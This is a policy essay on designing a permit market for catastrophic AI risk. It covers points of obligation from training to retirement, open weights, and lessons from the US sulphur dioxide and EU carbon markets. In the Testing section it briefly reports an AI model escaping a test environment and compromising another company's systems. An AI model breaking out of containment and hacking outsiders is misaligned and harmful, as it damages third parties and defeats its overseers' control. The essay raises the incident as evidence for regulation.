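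Christoph argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". This is plausible as long as the prices push developers in the right direction. Carbon regulators can safely use fuel as a stand-in for emissions, because a tonne of a given fuel always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide. But the risk per computing operation differs between models and changes as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with a lot of compute may be of little concern, while some trained with much less may be dangerous.

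They defend compute as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but say it generally shouldn't determine which safeguards a developer needs. Koessler and colleagues similarly would not use compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because it is an imperfect guide to capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to risk. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time to an evaluation that corrects the mistake. A permit market without a multiplier has no such correction, and it gives developers a financial reason to seek out the dangers that require the fewest permits.

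Christoph uses a multiplier to add the correction, and presents permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reporting. A regulator could begin with a narrow range of multipliers and widen it as evaluations improved. In the meantime, it could refuse permission for any system that looked too dangerous, however many compute permits the developer held.

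## Training, internal use, release or update: when a developer must hold permits

Whether permits cover risk or compute, the rules must set a *point of obligation*, the event that makes a developer owe them. In the EU carbon market, a plant owes a permit for each tonne it emits and surrenders it the following year. An AI model can create risk from the first day of training until its developer deletes the last copy. Because a catastrophe could leave nobody able to pay afterwards, a developer would have to hold its permits before each stage begins.

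### Training

A model can already do harm during training if its developer lets it practise with software tools on live computers. Thieves could also steal its weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. There seems to be no published estimate of how often either would lead to a catastrophe.

Existing rules use training compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The July 2026 text of a U.S. bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier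 model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. Other details of the July text may also have changed.

A permit due at the start of training would cover even models that never reach the public. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so assessors would have to guess its risk from earlier models and the developer's plans.

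Requiring permits only at release would allow better risk estimates but make a project harder to stop. Suppose a model costs $5bn to train and would earn $12bn, and the permits to release it cost $9bn. A developer that knew the permit price beforehand wouldn't train the model, because it would lose $2bn. If it learned the price only after training, it would buy the permits, because releasing the model would still recover $3bn of the $5bn already spent.

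### Testing

According to the policy newsletter The Framework (2026), an OpenAI model escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was apparently not the only case, since Representative Sara Jacobs complained in a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

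These intrusions were not catastrophes, and we can't convert them into risk units without knowing how many tests ran safely and how often an escape would end in disaster. But they show that a model can harm outsiders without any customer using it. A permit that covered only public use would not have covered the July incident, whether or not the model was already on sale.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation, so a developer can allow such access without publishing the report required on deployment. A developer must report losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, but that report comes after the risk has been taken.

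Requiring permits for testing could discourage developers from running tests if they don't also need permits for service. Suppose extra tests add 10 units of risk but lead to fixes that cut the model's risk in service by 50 units a year. A developer that needs permits for both stages saves 40 permits in the first year by running the tests. If it needed permits only for testing, it would save permits by skipping the tests, and if it needed them only for service, it would have little reason to run the tests safely.

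### Internal use

Companies also use models for their own coding and research, sometimes long before release. These models may have wide access to the company's systems, and most of the evidence about their behaviour stays inside the company. ARI wants the federal government to have information about these models and about how far companies are automating AI research.

California's SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It also requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risk from internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 with a federal draft from June 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also require reports on internal use and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend that use in an emergency.

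*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains how the two newest proposals in Congress differ on when oversight applies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs and two colleagues, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

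The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But the Commission treats a developer's work before and after market entry as part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Act may therefore cover the development of a model that later goes on sale, but it probably doesn't cover a model that the company keeps for itself.

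A permit market would make this gap more serious. At $30m a unit, permits to offer the public a model with 300 units of risk a year would cost $9bn a year. If internal use needed no permits, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in-house and still profit from the model's research. Requiring permits for internal use would remove that advantage, but inspectors would need access to the company's computers or usage logs to enforce the requirement.

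### Release

Public release exposes a model to people who want to misuse it. It is also the easiest stage to observe, which helps explain why so many rules start there. But a release requirement needs enough assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that such a requirement is effective only if CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, can keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could perhaps do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. In a permit market, a backlog of assessments would also leave developers unsure how many permits to buy.

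| Law or bill | Trigger | What a permit with the same trigger would miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Probably models that a company only uses itself |
| California's SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified model (with separate reports on internal use) | Accidents in training and testing |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release | All risk before release |
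| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Accidents in training and in the tests themselves |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Starting a training run above 10^26 operations | Dangerous models trained with less compute |

### One permit for the release, or one for every year?

A single permit for the act of release is poorly suited to the risk from a model in service, because that risk continues for as long as people use the model. The risk of an accident during training ends when training does, unless the model or its weights have already escaped.

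Suppose a release permit covers only a model's first year, and every model stays in service for four years with the same yearly risk. Developers use the full ceiling of 1,000 units on new releases each year. By the fourth year, the models in service carry 4,000 units of risk, although every developer has obeyed the rules.

The regulator could instead require permits for all four years at release. The developer of a model that adds 300 units of risk a year would then have to surrender 1,200 permits at once, more than the whole ceiling, although the model never adds more than 300 units in a year. Withdrawing the model early would also not reduce the number of permits the developer needs, because it would already have surrendered them all.

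Yearly permits avoid both problems. The developer pays for another year only if the model is worth it, and a safer successor costs less to run. Yearly permits would also apply, from their first year, to models released before the law took effect. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and a release permit on that timetable would never apply to models already in service.

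The drawback is less certainty for customers. A hospital could lose a model it relies on if permits became too expensive. Selling some permits several years ahead would reduce that danger.

### Updates by the developer and by others

Developers often change a model after release by training it further or giving it new tools. These changes can make the model safer or more dangerous, and the regulator has to decide which changes need a new assessment.

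Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's own later training never creates a new model, as Orrick explains. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but its duties cover only the modification. If the company can't know or estimate the original training compute, a fixed threshold applies instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

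These thresholds can be far apart. If the original training took 10^26 operations, a company that knows this may use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't know may use only a tenth as much.

A one-third test would miss many risky changes. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards while using far less than a third of the original compute. Four companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. If each counted only its own compute, none would become a provider, even though together they would have used more compute than the original training.

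The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as a new feature, a new way to fine-tune the model or the release of its weights. This definition would cover a dangerous change that uses too little compute to trigger a compute test. However, it requires a judgement about each change, and the bill leaves the detailed criteria to later regulations.

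### One model from training to retirement

Suppose training and testing a model carry 100 units of risk, and the model then adds 300 units a year in service. After a year in service, an update adds another 50 units a year. Six months later, the developer shuts the model down and deletes its weights. The table compares the risk the model adds with the permits its developer would owe under three flawed rules.

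| Year | Risk actually added | One charge per event | Update charged twice | Update split into exempt parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: training and testing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2: release and first year in service | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 3: update on the first day | 350 | 50 | 400 | 300 |
| 4: shutdown after six months | 175 | 0 | 175 | 150 |
| Total | 925 | 450 | 975 | 850 |

With one charge per event, the developer pays for training, release and the update, but not for keeping the model in service after its first year, which leaves more than half the risk uncharged.

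The regulator double counts if it requires permits for 50 units for the update and then reassesses the updated model at 350 units a year, because the 350 already includes the 50. The same mistake can happen between companies. If another company makes the update and runs the modified model for the developer's existing customers, it should have to hold permits for 50 units. Requiring 350 from it while the developer still holds permits for 300 would count the original model twice.

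The last column shows what happens if the regulator exempts any update that adds less than 10 units a year. The developer splits its update into ten parts of 5 units each and releases them all on the same day. Each part is exempt, so the model's charge stays at 300 units a year while its risk rises to 350.

One rule prevents both errors. At any time, a model has a single assessed rate of risk, in units per year, and the permits owed are that rate multiplied by the time it applies. An update carries no charge of its own, but changes the rate from the day it goes live. The example then comes to

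100 + (300 × 1) + (350 × 1.5) = 925.

Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by splitting the update, because ten parts of 5 units still bring the rate to 350. If it releases one part at the start of each of the first ten months, it owes about 331 units for that year, which is fair because the public bears less risk.

Assessors couldn't fully examine every small change, so the regulator would have to add up the changes since the last full assessment. It could accept the developer's own estimates until their total reached 10 units a year, then assess the current version and charge for the updates from the dates they went live. A deposit of 10 permits would cover the risk in the meantime. A full assessment at least once a year would catch a developer that reported every change as zero.

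The rule also rewards safety fixes, because a patch that removes 50 units of risk a year reduces the number of permits the developer needs as soon as it is deployed. A fee for every update would instead give the developer a reason to delay the patch.

The charge for training and testing also needs a clear boundary. Suppose a model copies itself to outside computers during a test and causes a disaster two years later. The regulator should count that possibility in the 100 units for training and testing, because the developer loses control during the test. Counting it again in the yearly rate would charge the developer twice for the same risk.

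### Retirement and open weights

Taking a model out of service removes most of the risk, but someone could still steal its stored weights. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes storage in its definition of catastrophic risk. A permit system could also cover storage by charging a small amount each year until the developer deletes the weights.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can retire the model. A bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop the model on the company's own servers, but not the copies that other people had downloaded. If permits were yearly, the developer of an open-weight model could not save money by ending the risk, and if the developer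 went bankrupt, nobody would be left to buy the permits.

The regulator would therefore have to collect permits for the future risk before the developer released the weights, and the number depends heavily on how the risk changes after release. Suppose an open-weight model adds 300 units of risk in its first year. If defences improve and the yearly risk halves each year, the total over ten years is about 600 units. If the risk stays constant, the total is 3,000. If it grows by 20% a year because people find better ways to use the model, the total is about 7,800. The assessment also has to include changes that other people will make to the model, such as removing its safeguards.

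Under an annual ceiling of 1,000 permits, demanding all 3,000 from the year of release would amount to a ban. A more accurate rule would date permits for particular years and require the developer to hand over 300 for each of the next ten. The model would then use 300 units of each year's ceiling and leave 700 for everyone else. Three such releases in the same year would take up 900 of the 1,000 units for a decade, and the regulator could not reverse the decision to allow them if the models proved more dangerous than expected.

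Existing rules give open weights some special treatment. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification even if the public could already use the model through the company's servers. The EU exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

A developer might argue that its weights add little risk because a similar model is already available to download. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, that would not be a general excuse, because information a model gives out is disregarded only if people can already find it in a source other than another foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A permit regulator would need a similar rule, or the developer of each new open model could avoid most of the charge by citing the previous one.

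## The US sulphur dioxide market: auctions, banking and borrowing

The Acid Rain Program already uses permits dated by year, which open-weight models would seem to require. A power plant can use each permit from its stated year onward, and the government auctions some permits seven years before that date. The programme has run long enough to show how companies behave when they can save permits, and what happens to saved permits when the rules change.

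### Free permits for existing plants

Congress created the programme in 1990. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that it covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995, and from 2000 about 3,200 units under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Officials set the cap roughly at the point beyond which they expected further cuts to become much more expensive, and they wanted cuts large enough to satisfy environmentalists. They didn't derive it from costs and benefits because no credible estimates of the benefits existed. An AI regulator would probably have to set its risk ceiling in a similar way.

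Power plants received almost all the permits free. Utilities would have fought an auction, and politicians valued being able to decide who got the permits. Free permits for AI developers would have the same political appeal, but the regulator would need a rule for allocating them. If it allocated them by last year's assessed risk, the most dangerous developer would get the most permits, and a developer that expected this rule would have a reason to delay making its system safer.

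Between 1990 and 2004, sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell by 36%, although coal-fired generation grew by 25%. Estimates of the cost saving compared with conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%, depending on which rules researchers used for comparison. Trading did not cause all of the cuts. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts to the deregulation of railways, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheap to ship east.

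### How to auction the rest

Companies planning new power stations feared that the established utilities would hoard permits. Congress therefore required the EPA to hold back about 2.8% of the permits each year, auction them, and return the proceeds to the utilities.

In these pay-as-bid auctions, the highest bidders win and each pays its own bid. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price, usually the lowest winning bid. In EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction*, 14 bidders shared 125,000 permits. The highest bid was $1,700 and the lowest winning bid was $860.07, but the average price paid was only $883.10, evidently because most bidders had tried to guess the lowest price that would win.

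Congressional staff expected pay-as-bid to raise more money because they thought buyers would bid what the permits were worth to them. Schmalensee, who was then working for the government, spent hours trying to talk them out of this and "was accused of not understanding basic economics". He tells the story in a footnote to *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey, 1996).

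The auctions also let private owners offer permits for sale. The EPA matched the seller with the lowest asking price to the highest remaining bidder, and the seller received that bid. Sellers could therefore get a better price by asking for less. Cason (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Seller Incentives in the EPA's Emission Trading*, tested the rule in reverse, with buyers in the sellers' position. In theory, more competition should make the distortion worse, with each of three competing buyers bidding 50% more than the item was worth to them and each of six bidding 71% more. Buyers facing human opponents bid even higher than the theory predicted.

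The flaw had little effect in practice. Joskow and colleagues found that companies had traded about 6.7 million permits privately by March 1996, compared with 0.8 million through the auctions, and almost no private sellers had used the first two auctions. The auctions were useful mainly as a source of information about prices. Forecasters had expected prices of $250 to $350, and two early private deals were at $265 and $300, but the first auction cleared at $131. Private prices later moved close to auction prices. With only three AI developers, there might be too few private deals to correct a badly designed auction.

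Uniform pricing can also make it easier for bidders to collude when there are few of them (Klemperer 2002). In the invented market, suppose that A, B and C agree to take 500, 350 and 150 permits. Each bids $100m a permit for nearly all of its share and $1m for the last few. The lowest winning bid is $1m, so everyone pays $1m a permit and the auction raises $1bn instead of $30bn. A developer that tried to take many more permits would have to outbid a rival's $100m, and would then pay that price for every permit it bought. A minimum price would limit the lost revenue, but the law forbids one in the Acid Rain Program, according to the bidding guide from EPA (2026).

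### When one developer can move the price

In a competitive market, the initial allocation of permits doesn't affect how much each firm cuts its emissions. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1982) examines what changes when one firm is large enough to move the price. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) explains that a large firm sells too few permits, to keep the price up, if it starts with more than it would hold under competition, and buys too few, to keep the price down, if it starts with fewer. The distortion disappears only if the firm starts with the number it would hold under competition.

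In the invented market, A would hold 500 permits under competition. The table compares the earlier case, in which A starts with 600, to two others, assuming that B and C share the rest and take the price as given.

| A's free permits | A's trade under competition | A's most profitable trade | Permit price | Total cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Buys 100 | Buys 67 | $26.7m | $9.1bn |
| 500 | None | None | $30.0m | $9.0bn |
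| 600 | Sells 100 | Sells 67 | $33.3m | $9.1bn |

A regulator could avoid these losses altogether only by knowing each developer's costs in advance, and then it would hardly need a market.

Auctioning every permit can make things worse, because A then starts with none. Montero shows that a large buyer may do best by skipping the auction and buying from the winners afterwards. If A did this, it would buy 333 permits at $13.3m each. Its bill, including safety work, would fall from $19.5bn to $15.3bn, but the total cost of the cuts would rise from $9bn to $11.8bn.

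### Buying permits to keep a rival out

A developer may buy permits to keep a competitor out of the market. Suppose A and B already have the permits they need and the regulator auctions the last 150. C can't launch its model without them and expects a profit of $6bn from the launch, so it would pay up to $40m a permit. If C's launch would cost A $8bn in lost profits, A would pay up to $53m a permit and leave them unused. An established company will often outbid a newcomer because competition passes some of the profits to customers, so the established company loses more than the newcomer gains.

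This abuse is odd because it lowers total risk to 850 units. Environmental groups have the same effect on pollution when they buy permits and destroy them, and the EPA lets them bid. But A could save its permits for later, and C's system might have been safer.

The theory of such tactics is less settled than Hahn's result. Montero credits Misiolek and Elder with noticing in 1989 that a large firm might use the permit market to raise its rivals' costs. But in his numerical example, the large firm trades exactly as many permits as it would without this motive, because it also produces less and so needs fewer. A developer that needs all 150 permits to launch is easier to shut out than the rivals in his example, which shrink gradually as permits become more expensive.

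The sulphur dioxide market offers only limited reassurance about market power. Four companies received 43% of the permits for 1995–99, but Montero reports no sign of it. Those companies later bought heavily, which doesn't fit the theory of a large seller holding back supply. He adds that nobody had tested for market power directly by comparing permit prices with firms' marginal costs. Many of the companies were also regulated utilities with their own customers, so they had little to gain from putting one another out of business.

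The usual remedy is a holding limit, which Tietenberg describes as routine in fisheries. It would work badly with three developers, because a limit of 400 permits each would stop A from holding the 500 it has in the lowest-cost allocation, and would raise the cost of the cuts to $10bn. A better rule might let each developer hold, say, 10% more than its assessed risk. That would prevent large stockpiles, but it would give A a reason to exaggerate its risk when it wanted to hoard. The regulator could also reserve some permits for newcomers.

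Montero proposes a more elaborate remedy, a uniform-price auction with rebates. After its rebate, each buyer pays what its permits would have been worth to the other buyers, so it gains nothing by understating its demand. In the invented market, A, the largest source of risk, would pay $4.5bn for 500 permits, or $9m each, while C, the smallest, would pay $3.75bn for 150, or $25m each. That difference would be hard to defend in public. The rebate also wouldn't stop A from outbidding C to keep it out.

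An AI permit market should at least have someone monitoring it for anti-competitive conduct. Massachusetts employs an outside firm, Potomac Economics (2026), to do this in its market for power-plant carbon permits, both at auction and in resale. Ten bidders took part in the March 2026 auction of current-year permits, several times as many as an AI auction would probably attract.

### Saving permits, and losing the savings

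Companies can use a sulphur permit in the year it is issued for or any later year, so they can bank permits but not borrow them. Expecting the tighter cap of 2000, they used 26.4 million of the 38.1 million permits issued for 1995–99 and saved nearly all the rest. Early forecasts of the bank had ranged from two million to ten million permits. In *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, Ellerman and Montero compared the pattern of banking with a model of efficient saving and found it "surprisingly efficient", although many observers thought companies were saving too much.

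The savings let companies exceed the later cap legally. Power plants emitted 10.2 million tons in 2004, about 14% above the 8.95 million limit.

A bank of saved permits is more worrying if one company owns it. Montero summarises a model he developed with a colleague, Liski, in which a large firm starts with all the saved permits. The firm holds on to them for too long, which raises the initial price by 55% and the industry's costs by 28%. When the large firm has none and must buy, it raises costs by only 7%, because the other firms know it will need more later and refuse to sell cheaply.

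Politics damaged the sulphur market much more than hoarding did. By the early 2000s, researchers had found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were killing people. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that put the programme's annual benefits, nearly all of them to health, at $59bn to $116bn and its costs at $0.5bn to $2bn. The cap was too loose, but the law gave the EPA no power to tighten it.

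In 2005 the agency instead issued a rule that would have required plants in many states to surrender two extra permits for every ton. Old permits would still count, so their price rose from $273 in the 2004 auction to more than $1,200 in 2005. Several states and utilities sued. On 11 July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. A replacement in 2011 set separate limits for each state and allowed little trading between them, which left federal permits with almost no use. They sold for 56 cents in 2012. In EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*, a single bidder, listed as "J. M.", bought all 250,000 permits for one cent each. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* had no bids.

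Sulphur dioxide emissions still fell to 852,000 tons by 2022, 93% below 1995, according to EPA's *2022 Progress Report At A Glance* (2024). The losses fell on companies that had saved permits, often by cutting pollution early. An AI regulator would need the legal power to lower its ceiling when evidence changed, and it should announce beforehand what would then happen to saved permits. If the ceiling fell from 1,000 units to 500 and old permits kept their full value, 1,000 saved units would equal two years of permits under the new ceiling.

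### Why firms prefer to pollute early

*A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) works out what firms do when they can freely save permits for later years or borrow them from future years. A firm would rather spend $30m next year than this year, because it can earn interest in the meantime. It therefore borrows permits and delays emission cuts until next year's cuts cost more than this year's by the rate of interest.

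Over two years of the invented market, with 1,000 permits for each year and an interest rate of 5%, developers would take 1,015 units of risk in the first year and 985 in the second. The price would rise from $29.3m to $30.7m. At an interest rate of 15%, they would take 1,042 units in the first year and 958 in the second.

If each unit does the same harm in either year, society would do better with an even split. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, find that firms left to themselves tend to pollute too much early and too little later. An intertemporal trading ratio corrects this by charging interest in permits. A developer that borrowed 100 permits would have to return 105 a year later, and would no longer gain by waiting. *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions* shows that the right total and the right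 ratio together produce the best path. The best ratio depends on how the damage from a unit changes over time, so it needn't match the interest rate.

A symmetrical ratio would also add interest to saved permits, which could push total risk above the ceiling. If developers saved 250 permits in each of four years at 5%, they would have 1,131 to use in year five instead of 1,000, and the five-year total would exceed 5,000 units. To keep the total fixed, a regulator could apply interest to borrowed permits but not to saved ones.

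### Who should object to saved risk?

Saving permits seems harmless when they earn no interest. If developers use 750 of their 1,000 permits in each of the first four years, they can use 2,000 in year five. The chance of a catastrophe within the five years is then 0.4991%, compared with 0.4990% if they use 1,000 every year. Someone who only wants the world to get through the five years has little reason to object. Saving also delays the risk, which adds about 22 hours of survival on average if a catastrophe would end everything.

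Anyone who reads the ceiling as a promise about each year should object, because the risk in year five is twice the ceiling. Anyone who arrives in year five, such as a newborn, should also object, because they face the more dangerous year without having benefited from the safer ones. A regulator might object too, because the saved permits could allow a single system far riskier than any it had assessed before.

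Saving pollution permits also leaves a lasting benefit that saving risk permits does not. When a power plant emitted a ton less in 1996, less pollution fell on nearby lakes, and they were cleaner afterwards. But after four years without a catastrophe, the world is in the same state whether developers took 750 units of risk a year or 1,000. When developers want to use their saved permits, people will be asked to accept double the usual risk in return for earlier restraint that left no lasting benefit. They would have a good argument for cancelling the permits. Developers who expected this would use all their permits each year instead of saving any, so the risk would never fall below the annual limit.

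### Does a catastrophe cancel the debt?

Borrowing seems especially flawed when permits cover catastrophe, because a developer that takes extra risk now and promises to take less later will never have to keep the promise if the catastrophe happens first.

The numbers show that this matters very little. Suppose developers borrow 250 permits from next year, so they take 1,250 units this year and 750 the year after. The chance of a catastrophe over the two years is 1,999.1 in a million, against 1,999.0 without borrowing. A catastrophe cancels the debt only if it happens in the first year, and the chance of that is 0.125%. On average, about 0.3 units of repayment are lost. (A developer that privately put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 10% would see the loan as a much better bargain.)

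Ordinary default is far more serious. If there is a 20% chance that developers survive but don't repay, the expected loss is 50 units, about 160 times as much. This could happen if developers go bankrupt or the regulator forgives the debt.

The pressure to forgive the debt would be strong. To repay 250 units in the invented market, developers would have to cut 850 units instead of 600, doubling that year's costs from $9bn to $18bn. They might have to withdraw models that customers relied on. They could also point out, correctly, that last year's extra risk is over and did no harm. The same reasoning supports cancelling saved permits, but here it would favour the developers.

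They might even borrow because they expected forgiveness. With these cost lines, borrowing 250 units saves them $5.9bn in the first year and costs an extra $9.1bn in the second, so it normally loses money. At 5% interest, it becomes worthwhile if they think the chance of forgiveness is above about 31%. A regulator that allowed borrowing could ask for collateral, such as money or permits for later years, though it might hesitate to seize either from a company whose models the public needed. The Acid Rain Program avoided the problem by banning the early use of permits.

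### Limits on the bank

Expiry dates give less protection against a dangerous fifth year than they appear to. Even if each permit is valid only in its own year and the next, developers can still save 1,000 permits by using the oldest first.

| Year | New permits | Last year's permits used | New permits used | Risk taken (units) | Permits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 750 | 750 | 250 |
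| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 750 | 750 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 750 | 0 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

No permit expires, and year five is as risky as it would be without the expiry rule. But the rule does stop the bank from growing beyond one year's permits. After ten years of saving 250 a year, an unlimited bank would hold 2,500 permits and allow 3,500 units of risk in year eleven, while the expiry rule would allow at most 2,000. In the extreme case, all the permits expire together, as they did when the EU barred firms from carrying them out of the first phase of its carbon market. Holders then gain nothing by saving any in the final year.

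The regulator could instead limit the size of the bank. The EPA adopted a version of this, "allowance bank recalibration", in a plan for power-plant pollution that contributes to ozone. It has since suspended the trading programme, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Finalizes 2024 Cross-State Pollution Allowance Handouts to Plants*. For AI, a limit of 200 saved permits would keep any year's risk to 1,200 units, but developers that had reached the limit would lose their reason to reduce risk further.

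A limit on withdrawals addresses the objection to year five more directly. If developers could use no more than 1,250 permits in any year, they could still save 1,000, but would need at least four years to use those savings. The regulator would have to decide how to divide withdrawals among holders, perhaps by letting each use the same fraction of its savings.

All these limits reduce the benefit of banking. Feng and Zhao (2002), in *Alternative Intertemporal Permit Trading Regimes with Stochastic Abatement Costs*, find that banking is most valuable when costs vary a lot from year to year, especially when expensive years tend to follow cheap ones. AI developers may well face such swings, because a new safeguard could make one year's cuts cheap and a more capable model could make the next year's expensive. The same swings would also lead developers to bank the most permits, and using those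 permits would create the most dangerous single years.

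## The first phase of the EU carbon market: a cap set on uncertain estimates

Unlike American sulphur permits, which lost their value because the rules changed, the first EU carbon permits lost theirs because governments had set the cap before anyone knew how much carbon dioxide the covered plants emitted. An AI regulator would have to set its risk ceiling with far worse information.

### Twenty-five caps

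The EU treated 2005 to 2007 as a trial period with no central cap. Each of the 25 member states wrote a national allocation plan, which proposed a total and divided it among the country's plants. The European Commission could demand cuts. *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) describes an almost impossible timetable. Only five governments submitted their plans on time, and the Commission approved the last plan, Greece's, six months after the trial had begun.

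The Commission told governments to set their caps no higher than the emissions they expected anyway or the level that kept them on course for their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, whichever was lower. Most caps were close to recent emissions. Across the EU, they were supposed to cut emissions by one or two percent at most.

Even recent emissions were uncertain. Governments knew their countries' total emissions, but the covered plants produced only 30% to 70% of these, and nobody had collected separate figures for those plants. Governments therefore asked the companies for data. Ellerman and Buchner explain in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2006) that companies supplied it largely voluntarily and in a hurry, knowing that higher figures could bring them more free permits. Officials did check the figures against other sources, and companies had reason to object if a competitor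 exaggerated. The Commission also cut 290 million permits from the plans, leaving about 6.55 billion for the three years, or 2.18 billion a year.

### From €29 to nothing

| Date | Event | Price of a first-phase permit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | The trial period begins | €8–12, as forecast |
| Mid-2005 | Power companies buy, and few others sell | €20 or more |
| 24 April 2006 | Last day before countries start reporting emissions | €29.20 |
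| 28 April 2006 | Several countries have reported surpluses | €13.35 |
| Mid-May to late September 2006 | Full figures are public | About €15 |
| March 2007 | Traders expect a surplus for the whole period | About zero |

Analysts blamed the high prices of 2005 on a cold late winter, a dry summer in southern Europe and expensive natural gas, which made coal more attractive. Ellerman and Joskow add that many of the natural sellers were missing from the market. Western European governments had mostly assigned the expected shortage to power companies, which had to buy permits. The companies with spare permits were often small or in eastern Europe, where some of the registries needed to transfer permits weren't working yet. On 21 April 2006 a trade newsletter argued in an editorial that the CO2 price was still too low.

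Four days later, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their permits allowed. France and the Walloon region of Belgium also reported surpluses, and Spain's shortage was smaller than expected. By Friday the price had fallen 54% from Monday's close.

The Commission published figures for 21 countries on 15 May 2006. Plants in these countries had received an average of 1,829.5 million permits a year and had emitted 1,785.3 million tonnes in 2005, according to the press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations* (2006). Governments were holding back another 73.4 million permits a year for auctions and new plants.

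With data from 23 countries, Ellerman and Buchner put the surplus for 2005 at 81 million permits, or 3.9%. Lithuania's plants had about twice as many permits as they needed, while British plants emitted 18% more than their permits covered. The EU-wide surplus fell to 39 million in 2006. Both totals exclude the reserves. The European Commission (2008) reported that emissions rose by only 0.68% in 2007, after adjustment for changes in the number of plants.

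### Over-allocation or abatement?

A surplus can mean that governments issued too many permits, or that companies cut their emissions because permits were expensive. To separate these causes, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without the market.

Ellerman and Buchner started from the companies' own baseline figures, which centred on 2002 and added up to 2,078 million tonnes. They assumed that emissions would have grown by 1% to 2% a year after that, because the EU's economy had grown by almost 6% and emissions normally grow more slowly than output. That gives 2,140 to 2,210 million tonnes for 2005. Plants actually emitted 2,007 million, which implies a cut of 130 to 200 million tonnes.

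If companies had exaggerated their baselines, some of that cut was imaginary. All of it would be imaginary if the baselines were 5% too high in western Europe and 12% too high in the east. Ellerman and Buchner think errors that large are unlikely, and conclude that the true cut was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes. The table shows how much depends on where the true cut falls in that range.

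| Cut in emissions in 2005 (million tonnes) | Emissions without the market | Plants' permits minus those emissions | The same, including permits held in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,007 | +81 | +166 |
| 50 | 2,057 | +31 | +116 |
| 100 | 2,107 | −19 | +66 |
| 200 | 2,207 | −119 | −34 |

If the low end of the range is right, governments issued more permits than plants would have needed without a market. If the high end is right, the cap did require companies to cut emissions, and they cut more than they had to.

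Ellerman and Buchner also tried a second method that doesn't depend on the baselines. They divided each country's net surplus of permits by the total surplus of the plants that had permits to spare. Lithuania scores 1 because almost no plant there was short of permits, which suggests that the government was too generous. A country where many plants were short and many had spares scores closer to zero, as one would expect in a working market. They counted only the surpluses of countries that scored above 0.6 and estimated over-allocation at up to 100 million permits in 2005.

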